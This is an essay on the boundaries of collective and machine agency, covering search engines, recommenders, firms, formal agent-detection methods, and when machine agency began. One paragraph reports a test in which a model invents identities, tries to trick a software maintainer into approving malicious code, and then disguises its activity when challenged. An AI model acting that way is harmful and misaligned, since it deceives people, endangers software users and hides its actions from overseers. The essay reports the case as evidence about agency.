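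Google Search also learns which pages suit a query. That process might begin when a new page enters the index and end when its position settles, with searchers' behavior as one of the steps in between. Searchers are therefore part of the process by which Google Search learns, though not of the process by which it answers a query. The experiments that retrained Google and Cliqz on less click data were attempts to block part of this learning process, although they removed click records rather than the searchers themselves.

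The weak point is the choice of where a process begins. If we said that the making of a chat assistant began in 2009, someone who posted on a forum that year would fall between the beginning and end of the process. With an early enough start, almost any cause could count as a constituent. We can reasonably require the process to be something the system does repeatedly in response to an input, as when a search engine learns about one page after another. Training on web text starts with text that already exists, so the text is the input and its writer is not part of the system.

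Baumgartner and Casini object that the revision abandons what made Craver's original idea interesting. Craver wanted constitution to be a different relation from causation, but in the revision a constituent is just a cause in the middle of a process. This objection seems right, and it makes the distinction between a part and a mere cause less sharp than it first appears. There is still a distinction, because the causes on the path between the input and the output differ from other causes.

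*From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* presents the overlap as an advantage. It argues that where things continuously affect one another, a cause may also be a genuine constituent. Two tennis players, for example, constantly respond to each other, and both are parts of the match, though neither is part of the other. Similarly, a searcher isn't part of the ranking software, but both can be parts of a learning process. A tennis match is not an agent, however, so showing that users are parts of such a process does not show that they are parts of an agent.

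### What would run down?

The enactive conception of agency provides a stricter test. In Ezequiel Di Paolo and Evan Thompson's 2014 version, an agent's processes keep one another going, and each would tend to run down without the others. Sunlight keeps a plant alive but is not part of it, because the sun would shine without the plant.

In a company, this test applies to people's activities rather than to the people themselves. If an insurer closes, its claims handlers live on, but they stop handling its claims. And if they all stop, the insurer will soon close. This partly answers Mingers's objection that organisations don't produce their members, because an insurer only has to sustain its employees' work, which it does by paying them and sending them claims.

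Tomczyk argues that only the enactive notion, not the one based on intentions, can show that a system with humans among its elements is an autonomous agent. Rust (2023) more cautiously suggests that some institutions may have a minimal kind of agency, which would consist more in responding to precedent than in striving to survive. That describes a court fairly well. Google's table of past clicks also ties present choices to earlier ones, but only because the clicks are useful evidence. Nobody has to justify a ranking that departs from them, whereas a judge has to justify departing from an earlier ruling.

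*Toward an Enactivist Account of What Constitutes Collective Action* (2025) applies the enactive approach to software. It starts from the question of how agents can constitute a further agent. Theorists of group agency face this question because a company consists of people, and enactivists face it because they hold that an individual agent is itself made up of smaller agents. The paper concludes that natural and artificial processes may help to constitute group agents that we usually think of as human, and that machine-learning recommendation algorithms do help to constitute some of them.

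The volunteers in a campaign group might have found one another only through a video site. They make videos, the site recommends these to sympathetic viewers, and some of those viewers join and make more. The group would gradually run out of volunteers if the site stopped recommending its videos, and the site would soon have nothing new from the group to recommend if the volunteers stopped making them. By the enactive test, the recommending of the group's videos is therefore part of the group, but the site's recommender as a whole is not, because it would keep running without the volunteers.

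Cristianini and colleagues claim nearly the reverse. They add people to an agent whose choices a program computes, whereas here a program's work becomes part of a group of people. The argument helps them a little, because it removes one reason to think that people and software can't belong to the same agent. But the campaigners share a purpose that they could revise together, and YouTube's viewers don't.

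The enactive test also depends heavily on how one describes an activity. If Google closed, people would stop clicking on its results but would still search the web on Bing. Similarly, if a firm closed, its drivers would stop driving its lorries but could still drive lorries elsewhere. Under the test, customers' purchases would also be part of a bakery, because buying bread there keeps the bakery going and can't continue without it.

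The enactive requirement of normativity is one way to separate these cases. An agent regulates its activity by its own norms, as a firm does when it tells its drivers where to go and corrects them if they deliver to the wrong address. A customer who buys rye instead of white has not made a mistake by the bakery's standards, and neither has a searcher who clicks on the fifth link instead of the first by Google's. Google may throw out clicks from automated programs, but that is closer to discarding a faulty measurement than to correcting a driver.

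### Five people

The tests give different results for people who all arguably contribute to a system. The employee in the table handles claims for an insurer. The rater is paid to score search results by Google's standards, and Google uses such scores to tune its ranking. The searcher clicks on a result, and Google logs the click. The writer posted on a forum in 2009, and a company later trained a chat assistant on the post. The last person uses a frozen model, whose parameters the company no longer changes.

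| | Does a component's job under the system's control? (Smart) | Does influence run both ways? (Craver) | Does the activity sustain the system and depend on it? (enactive) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Yes, a program could handle the claims | Yes | Yes, and the firm corrects mistakes | Part of the firm |
| Paid rater | Yes, Google sets the task | Yes, for raters as a group | Largely, though search would decline slowly without ratings | Part of how Google evaluates its results |
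| Searcher | Partly, she judges pages but for her own ends | Yes, most clearly for rare queries | Partly, rankings go stale without clicks, but she could search elsewhere | Part of the learning, not of the answering |
| Writer of old text | No, she finished before training began | No, she affected the model but it did not affect her post | No, she wrote without any help from the model | Only a cause |
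| User of a frozen model | Rarely, she usually sets the task | No, the model affects her but she does not change it | No, the model stays the same without her | Neither a part nor a cause of how the model behaves towards others |

A person can be a component of a company's process without belonging to the company. For example, a rater who worked for a contractor would do the same job in Google's evaluations as one who worked for Google.

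The writer and the user of the frozen model fail Craver's test in opposite directions. The user's case resembles Craver's example of blood flow to parts of the brain, which increases when someone performs a mental task. Preventing the increase doesn't prevent the performance, so Craver concluded that the increase is not part of the mechanism. He was perhaps going beyond his own rule. In the wording that Baumgartner and Casini quote, one establishes irrelevance by showing that influence fails in both directions, which leaves one-way cases undecided. The enactive test excludes the writer and the user more clearly.

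Even a frozen model responds to what its user types, so the user affects the rest of her own conversation. If the assistant asks which of two files she wants it to change, she briefly does what the bird-watchers do. Most of the time, though, she decides what to ask and whether to accept the answer. The original version of the extended mind thesis describes her better, because the assistant may be part of her thinking if she relies on it as Otto relies on his notebook.

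### Customers, conscripts and single clicks

Suppliers and customers are the hardest cases for anyone who wants to count users as parts, because they affect a firm at least as much as searchers affect Google. The requirements about control and correction exclude most of them, but a customer can still qualify. Someone who uses a self-service checkout does a cashier's job. The machine displays instructions for each step and alerts an assistant if she puts something in the wrong place. She is briefly a component of the shop's payment process because her work is directed and corrected in this way, not because the shop depends on her choice of groceries.

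One might also object that members of a group normally agree to join it or at least hold a position in it. Agreement can't be essential, since conscripts are part of an army. As for positions, List names three roles that can make a person responsible for what a group agent does: carrying out its actions (a manager), authorising them (a director or shareholder), and designing the organisation (a founder). An ordinary user of Google Search has none of these roles in it.

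But List offers the roles as conditions for responsibility, and he allows that people can be mere "ingredients in the group's organizational structure", perhaps unwittingly or involuntarily. A searcher's lack of a role is a good reason not to blame her for a bad ranking, but a weaker reason to deny that her click helped produce it. If membership also requires having some say in what the group does, she is part of the process that produces the ranking but not a member of the group.

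Google needs clicks, but it could delete almost any single one without consequence. This doesn't exclude the person who clicked from being part of the system, as Craver and colleagues' example of the kidneys shows. A healthy person has two kidneys, and either can regulate the blood's concentration on its own. Blocking one may therefore have no effect, but both are parts of the mechanism. Similarly, a director whose vote didn't change the result was still part of the board that voted.

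The fact that users are replaceable doesn't support counting them as part of the platform either. An engine needs petrol, and no particular drop matters, but petrol is not part of the engine. A body maintains its parts, such as its kidneys, whereas an engine burns its fuel. Platforms treat users a little like parts and a little like fuel. They work hard to keep people coming back, but once they have recorded a click, they need the person who made it only for further clicks.

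The case that feedback makes a person part of a system is strongest when the system elicits the feedback, uses it to decide what to do next, and continues to need more. Answers in the bird-identification system meet this standard. Programmers' reactions to Cursor's suggestions mostly meet it too, since the company retrained the model on them within hours. Clicks on rare queries and on breaking news come fairly close. The case is weaker for the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used in April 2025, because a user could rate an answer and never return to use the model that her rating had helped to change.

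In each of these cases, the person is part of a learning process, but only while it continues. If Cursor's makers had stopped retraining the model, programmers would have kept accepting and rejecting its suggestions as before, but they would no longer have been teaching it.

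## Can formal definitions or measurements find the edge of a collective agent?

Philosophers' tests for what is part of a system require someone to say first what the system is and what it does. Some computer scientists and biologists have tried to avoid this by defining agents so precisely that an experiment or a calculation could pick them out. If they succeeded, data could settle whether YouTube's viewers are part of an agent.

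### Would it act differently?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition for systems in which people and AI programs interact.

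In their main example, a mouse stands between two squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

A mouse that heads left has only a 0.3 chance of finding the cheese. If experimenters change this so that the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that has learned of the change will head left.

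The full test has five steps:

1. List the variables, such as the mouse's direction, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Separate each variable's value on one occasion from the rule that produces it, such as how often the mouse slips.
2. Change one rule, hold the others fixed except the one being watched, and see whether that one changes in response. Allow enough trials for learning.
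3. Repeat this with the watched variable made ineffective, for example by placing the mouse at random whichever way it heads. If the response disappears, the variable was adapting for the sake of its effects, so it is a decision.
4. Find out what the decision is for by cutting each outcome off from its further effects. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so position was only a means. It still adjusts to changes in how it can get the cheese, so the cheese is its goal.
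5. Assign decisions that serve the same goal to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the right answer under certain assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best available policy, which no real firm does.

### A recommender with two videos

Suppose a site with 1,000 visitors a day has two videos, one about knots and one about lathes. The knot video gets clicks from 30% of the people who see its thumbnail, and the lathe video gets clicks from 20%. The site shows the knot thumbnail to 900 visitors and the lathe thumbnail to the other 100, so that it keeps collecting data on both. Then knots go out of fashion, and the knot video's click rate falls to 10%.

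A frozen ranker goes on favouring knots indefinitely. A second ranker retrains every night on the last seven days of clicks. After k days at the new rate, its estimate for knots is:

30% × (7 − k)/7 + 10% × k/7

This is 21.4% after three days and 18.6% after four. The estimate for lathes is still 20%, so the ranker switches to lathes on the fifth day.

Now suppose advertisers had been paying 4 cents for a click on either video, but cut the price for the lathe video to 1 cent. Showing the lathe video to 100 people now brings in 20 cents, while showing them the knot video brings in 40. The retrained ranker still ranks the lathe video higher because its target is clicks. At the next quarterly review, the firm that owns the site notices the lost income, and its engineers change the target to revenue.

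| | Favoured video after knots go out of fashion | Favoured video after advertisers cut the price for lathes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen ranker | Knots | Knots |
| Ranker retrained on clicks | Lathes, from the fifth day | Lathes |
| Firm whose engineers can change the target | Lathes, from the fifth day | Knots, after the quarterly review |

The frozen ranker favours the more profitable video only by luck, like the rock in the pipe, so by this definition it is not an agent. The ranker together with its retraining is an agent that pursues clicks, and the firm is an agent that pursues revenue.

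Kenton and colleagues reach similar conclusions about simpler systems. A thermostat would not adapt if its heater started cooling the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this. They therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that creates them.

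Which system adapts depends on how long one waits. Within an hour, nothing on the site changes its policy. Within a week, the system made up of the ranker, its click records and its nightly training does, and within a year the firm does. Over decades, a whole industry might adapt as unprofitable firms close, even if no firm changes its methods. The procedure measures each rule after learning has settled, so someone has to decide which kinds of learning to wait for.

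Leaving out the slower processes can hide what a system is doing. Other researchers had proposed that a recommender should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the company may have built this model from past clicks. A change in how videos influence people would then alter the data, the model and finally the recommendations, so the recommender would still be adapting to its own influence on people.

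The viewers in the two-video example appear only as click rates, which are part of the ranker's environment. If their choices were added to the list of variables, each viewer would also count as an agent, because people would click differently if clicking had different results. The procedure groups decisions by the goals they serve. Viewers click to find something they enjoy, while the ranker selects videos to get clicks, so the procedure would normally identify the ranker and each viewer as separate agents. This is some evidence against the view of Cristianini and colleagues that the software and its users form one agent.

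The evidence is limited because the grouping rule is crude. When Kenton and colleagues applied it to a person and a robot with exactly the same goal, it merged them into one agent, which they regard as a mistake. It would presumably also merge two neighbours carrying a sofa who care only about getting it upstairs. The number of agents it finds can also depend on how detailed the description is. In one common design for a learning program, a "critic" estimates how good each action would be and an "actor" uses those estimates to choose what to do. A detailed description of this program yields two agents and a coarser one yields a single agent, and Kenton and colleagues accept both as accurate.

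### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer compares two kinds of explanation for what a system did. A device explanation gives a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent explanation gives a goal that the system pursues more or less competently. If the observer considers both kinds equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives:

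P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or many possible rules.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were reaching each of the balloons, and the possible rules based the next move only on the previous move and what was in front of the triangle. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 900 to one that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

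In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An observer who allowed for changes of goal would conclude that the triangle was almost certainly an agent, while one who didn't would find the device explanation much better.

The choice of device explanations matters just as much. Suppose the more popular of two videos keeps changing, and a site's ranker favours whichever is ahead every week for eight weeks. If an agent that seeks clicks would favour the leading video 90% of the time, it would do so eight times in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. For a device that picked at random, the probability would be 0.5⁸, or about 0.004. The observer should therefore be 99% confident that the ranker is an agent. Now suppose half the weight on devices goes to one that sorts the videos by recent clicks and also favours the leading video 90% of the time.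 The probability of the behaviour given a device rises to about 0.22, and the observer's confidence in an agent drops to about two thirds.

Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence, since they present the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge. Kenton and colleagues object that the method uses only a system's actual behavior, so it could wrongly classify the lucky rock as an agent. A more basic limitation for finding boundaries is that the method assumes a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs. An observer could apply it to YouTube's software, to the software with its viewers, and to the company, and might find that an agent explanation works well for all three.

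### Boundaries from information

Biologists also deal with individuals that have no obvious edge, such as ant colonies and mats of microbes. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an individual is a collection of things that carries information from its own past into its future. They measure this information with mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

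Let S be the present state of the system, E the present state of its environment and S′ the system's next state. Krakauer and colleagues define three quantities:

- Organismal individuality is I(S′; S), or how well the system's present predicts its future.
- Colonial individuality is I(S′; S | E), or what the system's present adds for someone who already knows the state of the environment.
- Environmental determination is I(S′; E | S), or what the environment adds for someone who already knows the state of the system.

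Suppose a site has two videos. If most of today's viewers finish the top video, it stays on top tomorrow. Otherwise, the site swaps them. Whichever video is on top, there is a 50% chance that most viewers finish it. Knowing only today's top video therefore doesn't help us predict tomorrow's, so organismal individuality is 0 bits. Knowing both the top video and the viewers' reaction lets us predict tomorrow's top video with certainty, so the other two quantities are 1 bit each. If we redraw the system's boundary to include the viewers' reaction, organismal individuality rises from 0 bits to 1.

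This apparent mathematical reason to include the viewers would also be a reason to include the weather. If rain and sunshine are equally common and each day's weather matches the previous day's nine times out of ten, adding the weather raises the score by another 0.53 bits, even though the weather has no effect on the site. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of organismal and colonial individuality never fall as the system grows, so finding a precise boundary would require a penalty for size.

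The answer then depends on the penalty for each added variable. At 0.6 bits, the viewers' reaction is inside the system and the weather is outside. At 0.5 bits both are inside, and above 1 bit both are outside. There are also many possible divisions to compare. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment, which is more than a million for 20 variables.

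*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* defines a group of species as an individual if the group predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding anything else makes the prediction worse. This definition gives an edge, but only among the variables that the modellers included, and they left out the non-living surroundings.

*Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) offers a more promising idea. It studies patterns in simple computer-generated worlds. As one setting of the method varies, individuals appear, split and merge. The range of settings over which a split lasts measures how individual the parts are. If the same approach worked for platforms, we should have little confidence in a boundary that appeared only at one particular setting, and more in one that lasted across many.

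Another popular candidate for a boundary is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking outside. On a video site, the displayed pages and the record of clicks might roughly form a blanket between the viewers and the ranking code. But each server might also have a blanket, and so might the whole company.

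Such boundaries are easy to find. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, defends the use of Markov blankets, yet writes that the probability of finding one approaches 1 as systems become more complex. These are "soft" blankets, which need not be completely sealed, and finding one around YouTube and its viewers would be very weak evidence that they form an agent. The strict definition is harder to meet. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) reports a test on simulated chemical spots that copy themselves. A spot's visible edge did not screen its inside from its outside, but a band of the surroundings about as thick as the spot's radius did. Even a strict blanket around YouTube and its viewers would establish only a kind of separation, which a sealed box of gas can also have.

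### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Kenton and colleagues need a list of variables, Orseau and colleagues need a set of rival explanations, and Krakauer and colleagues need a cost on size. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that some choice of this kind is unavoidable. They start from four requirements for agency, largely taken from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each depends on a commitment the observer has to make:

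- An agent needs a boundary, but there are often several plausible ones. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person, depending on what the person is doing with it.
- An agent must be the source of its actions, but whether it appears to be the source can depend on which causal variables the observer includes.
- An agent must have a goal, but some goal fits any behaviour, even that of a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees, so the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
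- An agent must adapt, but the observer has to decide what counts as adapting. A frozen ranker adapts in the sense that it shows different people different videos, but not in the sense of changing its rule for choosing them.

They call the whole set of commitments a reference frame and conclude that a system has agency only relative to one. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof and an exact definition of a frame to later work.

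The argument supports Abel and colleagues' claim that an observer has to choose a reference frame, but not their stronger claim that the choice is arbitrary. Someone walking through a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the track. Both figures are correct, but only the first helps to predict when she will reach the buffet car. Physicists also have a rule for converting speed from one frame to another, while nobody has an equivalent rule for agency.

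People who deal with a platform need different frames for different purposes. An engineer who wants to know why a page appeared tonight can treat the ranker as fixed. A video maker who wonders what the site will promote next month should include the ranker's retraining. A regulator considering a tax on advertising needs to know how the firm will respond, and would predict badly by studying only the ranker. The regulator's choice of frame is not a convention like driving on the left, where the alternative would work just as well if everyone adopted it.

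We therefore can't say whether YouTube and its viewers form an agent until we specify what kind of change we are interested in and over what period. Much of the answer is then a matter of fact. For example, we could ask whether viewers and software together would keep up total watch time after a popular channel closed, and whether they would do so because of a shared goal or separate ones. Some of the answer may remain a matter of convention, such as whether the click records are part of the ranker or part of its surroundings, if both choices lead to the same predictions.

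Abel and colleagues mention usefulness as one possible principle for choosing frames, but they leave open which principles are defensible. However, a frame can be useful for reasons unrelated to agency. For example, a tax office may find it convenient to treat a married couple as a unit, but this doesn't make the couple an agent.

### Scores for integration

Other researchers start with a group whose membership they already know and measure how closely its members' behaviour is connected. Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, used a quantity called phi, which neuroscientists had developed as a measure of consciousness in brains. In the simplest version they used, the calculation divides a group into the two parts that are most nearly independent. It then compares how well the whole group's state predicts its later state with how well each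 part's state predicts its own:

phi = I(whole now; whole later) − [I(part 1 now; part 1 later) + I(part 2 now; part 2 later)]

Suppose two people each hold up a red or a green card. If each always repeats their own last card, the pair carries 2 bits forward and each person carries 1, so phi is 2 − (1 + 1) = 0. If each instead copies the other's last card, the pair still carries 2 bits forward, but neither person's card predicts their own next card, so phi is 2 − (0 + 0) = 2.

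In the first of Engel and Malone's three studies, 68 groups of four people did tasks such as thinking of uses for a brick and copying out text together. The researchers recorded who was speaking or typing at each moment, ignoring what they said. Groups with higher phi tended to do better across the tasks. The correlation was 0.37, so phi accounted for about 14% of the variation in performance. Without one extreme group, the correlation was 0.29.

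The second study covered 999 Wikipedia articles. Engel and Malone calculated phi for each article's editors over the 60 days before the article moved to a new quality grade. Phi was highest for editors of articles that reached the top two grades, lower for those in the middle grades, and lower still for those in the lowest. Quality was still related to phi after Engel and Malone allowed for the number of editors and how often each had edited.

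For the third, they analysed traffic on one internet backbone link in California over six years, using samples of 100 machines at a time. Phi rose over the period with three methods of choosing the machines. When they chose machines at random, they found no significant trend. They had expected this because a random sample would miss most of the interactions.

These results about cooperation are interesting, but they can't tell us where a group ends, because the researchers decided who was in each group before they calculated anything. They also had to choose a time scale. For face-to-face conversation and internet traffic, they chose the interval with the highest average phi, which was about 2 seconds for conversation and a tenth of a second for the internet. Both are plausible, but an interval that suits conversation would be too short to detect a company that reconsiders its plans every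 quarter.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested whether groups of language models become more than collections of individuals. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each named a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The models could not communicate and did not know how many others were playing. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. To reach a target of 53, they had to behave differently from one another, because ten equal whole numbers add up to a multiple of ten.

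Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. In one, the models received only the rules. In another, each also received a persona, with an occupation and personality. In the last, they had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do. One of the tests for emergence used this formula, in which V is the group's total error and X₁ to X₁₀ are the individual guesses, adjusted for the target:

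score = I(V now; V later) − [I(X₁ now; V later) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V later)]

A positive score means the group's present error provides more information about its later error than the sum of what each individual guess provides on its own.

Only about 3.5% of the groups passed this test individually at the 5% level, fewer than chance would normally produce. The evidence was very strong when Riedl pooled the groups, and a different measure also found emergence in all three conditions. The conditions differed most clearly on another test, which measured how well three models' guesses together predicted the group's later error. The guesses helped predict that error only when the models had been told to think about the others. Riedl describes these groups as integrated, goal-directed units.

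That description may be too generous, because the groups whose members were told to think about one another did not succeed significantly more often. Success was associated with a combination of overlapping and complementary information, and neither alone predicted success. Riedl also cautions that this kind of structure can arise in very simple systems and does not imply sophisticated thought or consciousness. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends such tests for any claim that a group of models is more than the sum of its parts. This is good advice, but a group can be more than the sum of its parts without being an agent.

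The two people copying each other's cards have the highest phi possible for two people with two cards, yet they are not trying to achieve anything together. The machines on the Californian link became more integrated over the years, but that is no reason to think the link acquired goals. These measures describe how a group's present is related to its future. Agency also depends on what the group would do if its actions had different effects, and the two people would keep copying whatever the effects were.

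Riedl's game could be adapted to test this. Halfway through, the experimenter could start counting five of the ten guesses twice, without telling the players. A group that merely had a stable pattern would keep missing the target, while an adaptive one would find a new division of labour. But the recovery might not show that the group was an agent in its own right, because every player was told the group's goal and could have adapted to the feedback individually.

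## If firms and platforms are agents, when did machine agency begin?

Riedl's groups of language models date from 2025, but some writers think people have been building artificial agents for centuries. Others think nobody has built one yet. These writers mostly agree about what companies, search engines and language models do, but disagree about what an agent is and what makes an agent a machine.

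| Starting point | Rough date | What it takes to be a machine agent |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and states | 17th to 19th century | Beliefs, goals and a capacity to act on them, in any material |
| Platforms that learn from users | 1990s | Choices that follow from the system's own state and history, with people among its parts |
| Trained models acting alone | 2020s | Beliefs, goals and a capacity to act, in a device that needs no human members |
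| None yet | – | Self-maintenance, and action by norms of the system's own |

### Companies and states

The case for the earliest date starts from List's claim that group agents are AI systems on social hardware. List borrows the term "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who used it for procedures, such as voting systems, that people carry out much as a computer runs a program. Group agents and AI systems also both have to combine inputs from many sources, keep their judgments consistent, and revise them when new evidence arrives.

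List gives no starting date, but his definition implies a very early one. He counts churches as group agents, and the Catholic Church is about two thousand years old. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested that even a community of foragers might be a superintelligence compared with its individual members. If every organised group with beliefs and goals is an AI system, then artificial intelligence is about as old as organised groups, and calling a group a "machine" adds very little to calling it an "agent".

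Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, gives "machine" a more specific meaning. He argues that modern states, which date from the seventeenth century, and modern corporations, which date from the eighteenth and nineteenth, have more in common with smart machines than with their ancient predecessors, mainly because people can replicate them. Much the same blueprint has made Denmark and South Korea prosperous, though they have little else in common. Runciman denies that ancient Rome was a robot in this sense. After modern states and corporations arose, economies grew explosively and life expectancy more than doubled, a transformation he calls the First Singularity. States and corporations then built the computers that might bring about a second.

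The break with the ancient world is less sharp than this suggests, since Rome gave many towns in Spain nearly identical charters in the first century. Being easy to replicate also isn't evidence of agency, because recipes and tax forms are easy to replicate too. Runciman's criterion helps explain why modern organisations seem mechanical, but the case for calling them agents still depends on something like List's conditions.

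The computer scientist Danny Hillis emphasizes communication. The mathematician Norbert Wiener called armies, laboratories and corporations "machines of flesh and blood". In *The First Machine Intelligences*, Hillis replies that they were never only flesh and blood, because even in Wiener's time they could not operate without telephones, telegraphs and tabulating machines. In *Emergences*, Hillis (2019) added that companies could not grow very big before such technology because they could not hold together.

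The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the East India Company, founded in 1600, had grown very big. Hillis thought it was less tightly coordinated than a modern corporation. Brooks later pointed out that the company had developed its own information technology by having schools teach people to write and calculate uniformly, so that one clerk could replace another anywhere in its operations. This is a good reply, because if uniform handwriting counts as information technology, Hillis's hybrids of people and technology are centuries older than the telephone, and they emerged too gradually to have a first example.

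### Platforms and the dispute over "tool AI"

On the social-machine view of Cristianini and colleagues, a platform and its users can together be one agent. That suggests a starting date in the 1990s, when systems such as GroupLens began to use some readers' ratings of online messages to predict what other readers would like. A similar idea appeared at about the same time in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a 1993 essay by the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. He listed several ways superhuman intelligence might arise, one of which was that large computer networks "and their associated users" might wake up as a single entity, though the social-machine view does not require such an awakening.

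However, the definition behind this view also counts machines older than platforms as agents. It covers thermostats and paper bureaucracies, so it would presumably also cover the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in 1788 to keep their speed steady. A narrower kind of machine agency began in the 1990s, when software started choosing for each person separately and learning from what large numbers of people did.

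A 2012 dispute raised the question of whether such software acts at all. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of superintelligent AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps. In the passage quoted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he grants that it plans routes far better than he does, but denies that it has a "utility" it seeks to maximise. It displays information, he says, and he decides whether to use it.

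Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Karnofsky had described a much more capable Google Maps, a program that would predict the outcome of every possible action, score each outcome by what the user wanted, and report the best action. Such a program does nearly everything an agent does except carry out the plan, and its reports also have effects. Yudkowsky repeats an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that he will soon die whatever he does, and he kills himself in despair. The program would score this as a complete success because the disease is gone and the cure cost nothing.

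One commenter thought that this way of talking left out much of the system. The commenter argued that Google Maps also includes the servers and traffic sensors, the engineers who keep refining the software, the people who contribute local information, and the clicks that show how everyone uses it. This is close to the social-machine view, but the commenter concluded instead that it was meaningless to ask whether the total system was an agent.

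The question does have a meaning, although the commenter was right about how much lies behind the screen. Google Maps estimates traffic partly from drivers' phones, so drivers who follow its advice affect the advice that later drivers get. Suppose it sends people down a side street to avoid a jam until the side street jams too, and then sends them back to the main road. The software and the drivers are then adjusting to each other, but perhaps only to get each driver home quickly. If the system reliably sent one driver the slow way round to save a hundred others some time, that would be evidence of a goal for traffic as a whole.

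Karnofsky's distinction also affects the date. If displaying a suggestion isn't acting, a search engine is not an agent, and machine agency began when software first carried out its own choices, long before language models. Yudkowsky pointed out that factory robots, share-trading programs and the systems that adjust a car's fuel mix already acted without a person approving each step.

### Trained models acting alone

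In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that we have good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. He considers the objection that a language model may give different users inconsistent answers and may only be reproducing statistical patterns in text. In reply, he cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs may be useful for predicting text, just as they are for a person trying to get from Prague to Toronto. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that reliably track places and dates.

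These findings support the claim that models represent the world, but they are weak evidence that models have goals, because a model could have a unit that tracks where Paris is without wanting anything. A model's conduct is better evidence. Fourie describes a 2026 test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave a cybersecurity task to Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model researched the maintainers of a piece of software, invented several identities, and tried to trick a maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. It adapted its methods to an obstacle, as something with a goal would. The testers supplied the goal, but List's conditions don't specify where an agent's goals must come from.

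List writes in his earlier paper that driverless cars and some medical and military systems have people dealing with artefacts as genuine decision-makers, perhaps for the first time in history. This seems to conflict with his claim in the same paper that group agents are AI systems, since on that view companies were artificial decision-makers long before. The two claims are compatible if an artefact has to be a manufactured device. But then a driverless car is new because it decides without human members, not because it is an artificial agent.

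### No machine agency yet

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three enactive requirements to language models and conclude that they meet none of them:

- Individuality: it is hard even to say what the system is. It might be the text that the model is processing, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which would run any other program just as well. None of these produces or maintains itself.
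- Normativity: engineers choose the error measure that shapes the model in training. The model is at no risk of breaking down if it answers badly, and it notices its mistakes only if someone asks it to look for them.
- Interactional asymmetry: the model does nothing until a prompt arrives, and it keeps no memory except the text itself. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

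Barandiaran and Almendros describe how developers tried to make up for these deficiencies. Between March and June 2023, projects such as AutoGPT multiplied, giving models tools, plans and external memories. They accept that this brings models closer to meeting the third requirement, because a model that reads its own notes is responding partly to itself. They still call the result an automaton, because it neither maintains itself nor has norms of its own.

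The claim about mistakes is out of date, because developers now train models to check their own work as they go. The point about self-maintenance still holds, because a model's parameters stay the same when nobody is running it, and it does not have to do anything to continue existing. A company has to keep working to survive, and it enforces its own norms, so by the enactive standard the East India Company probably came closer to being an agent than any language model has.

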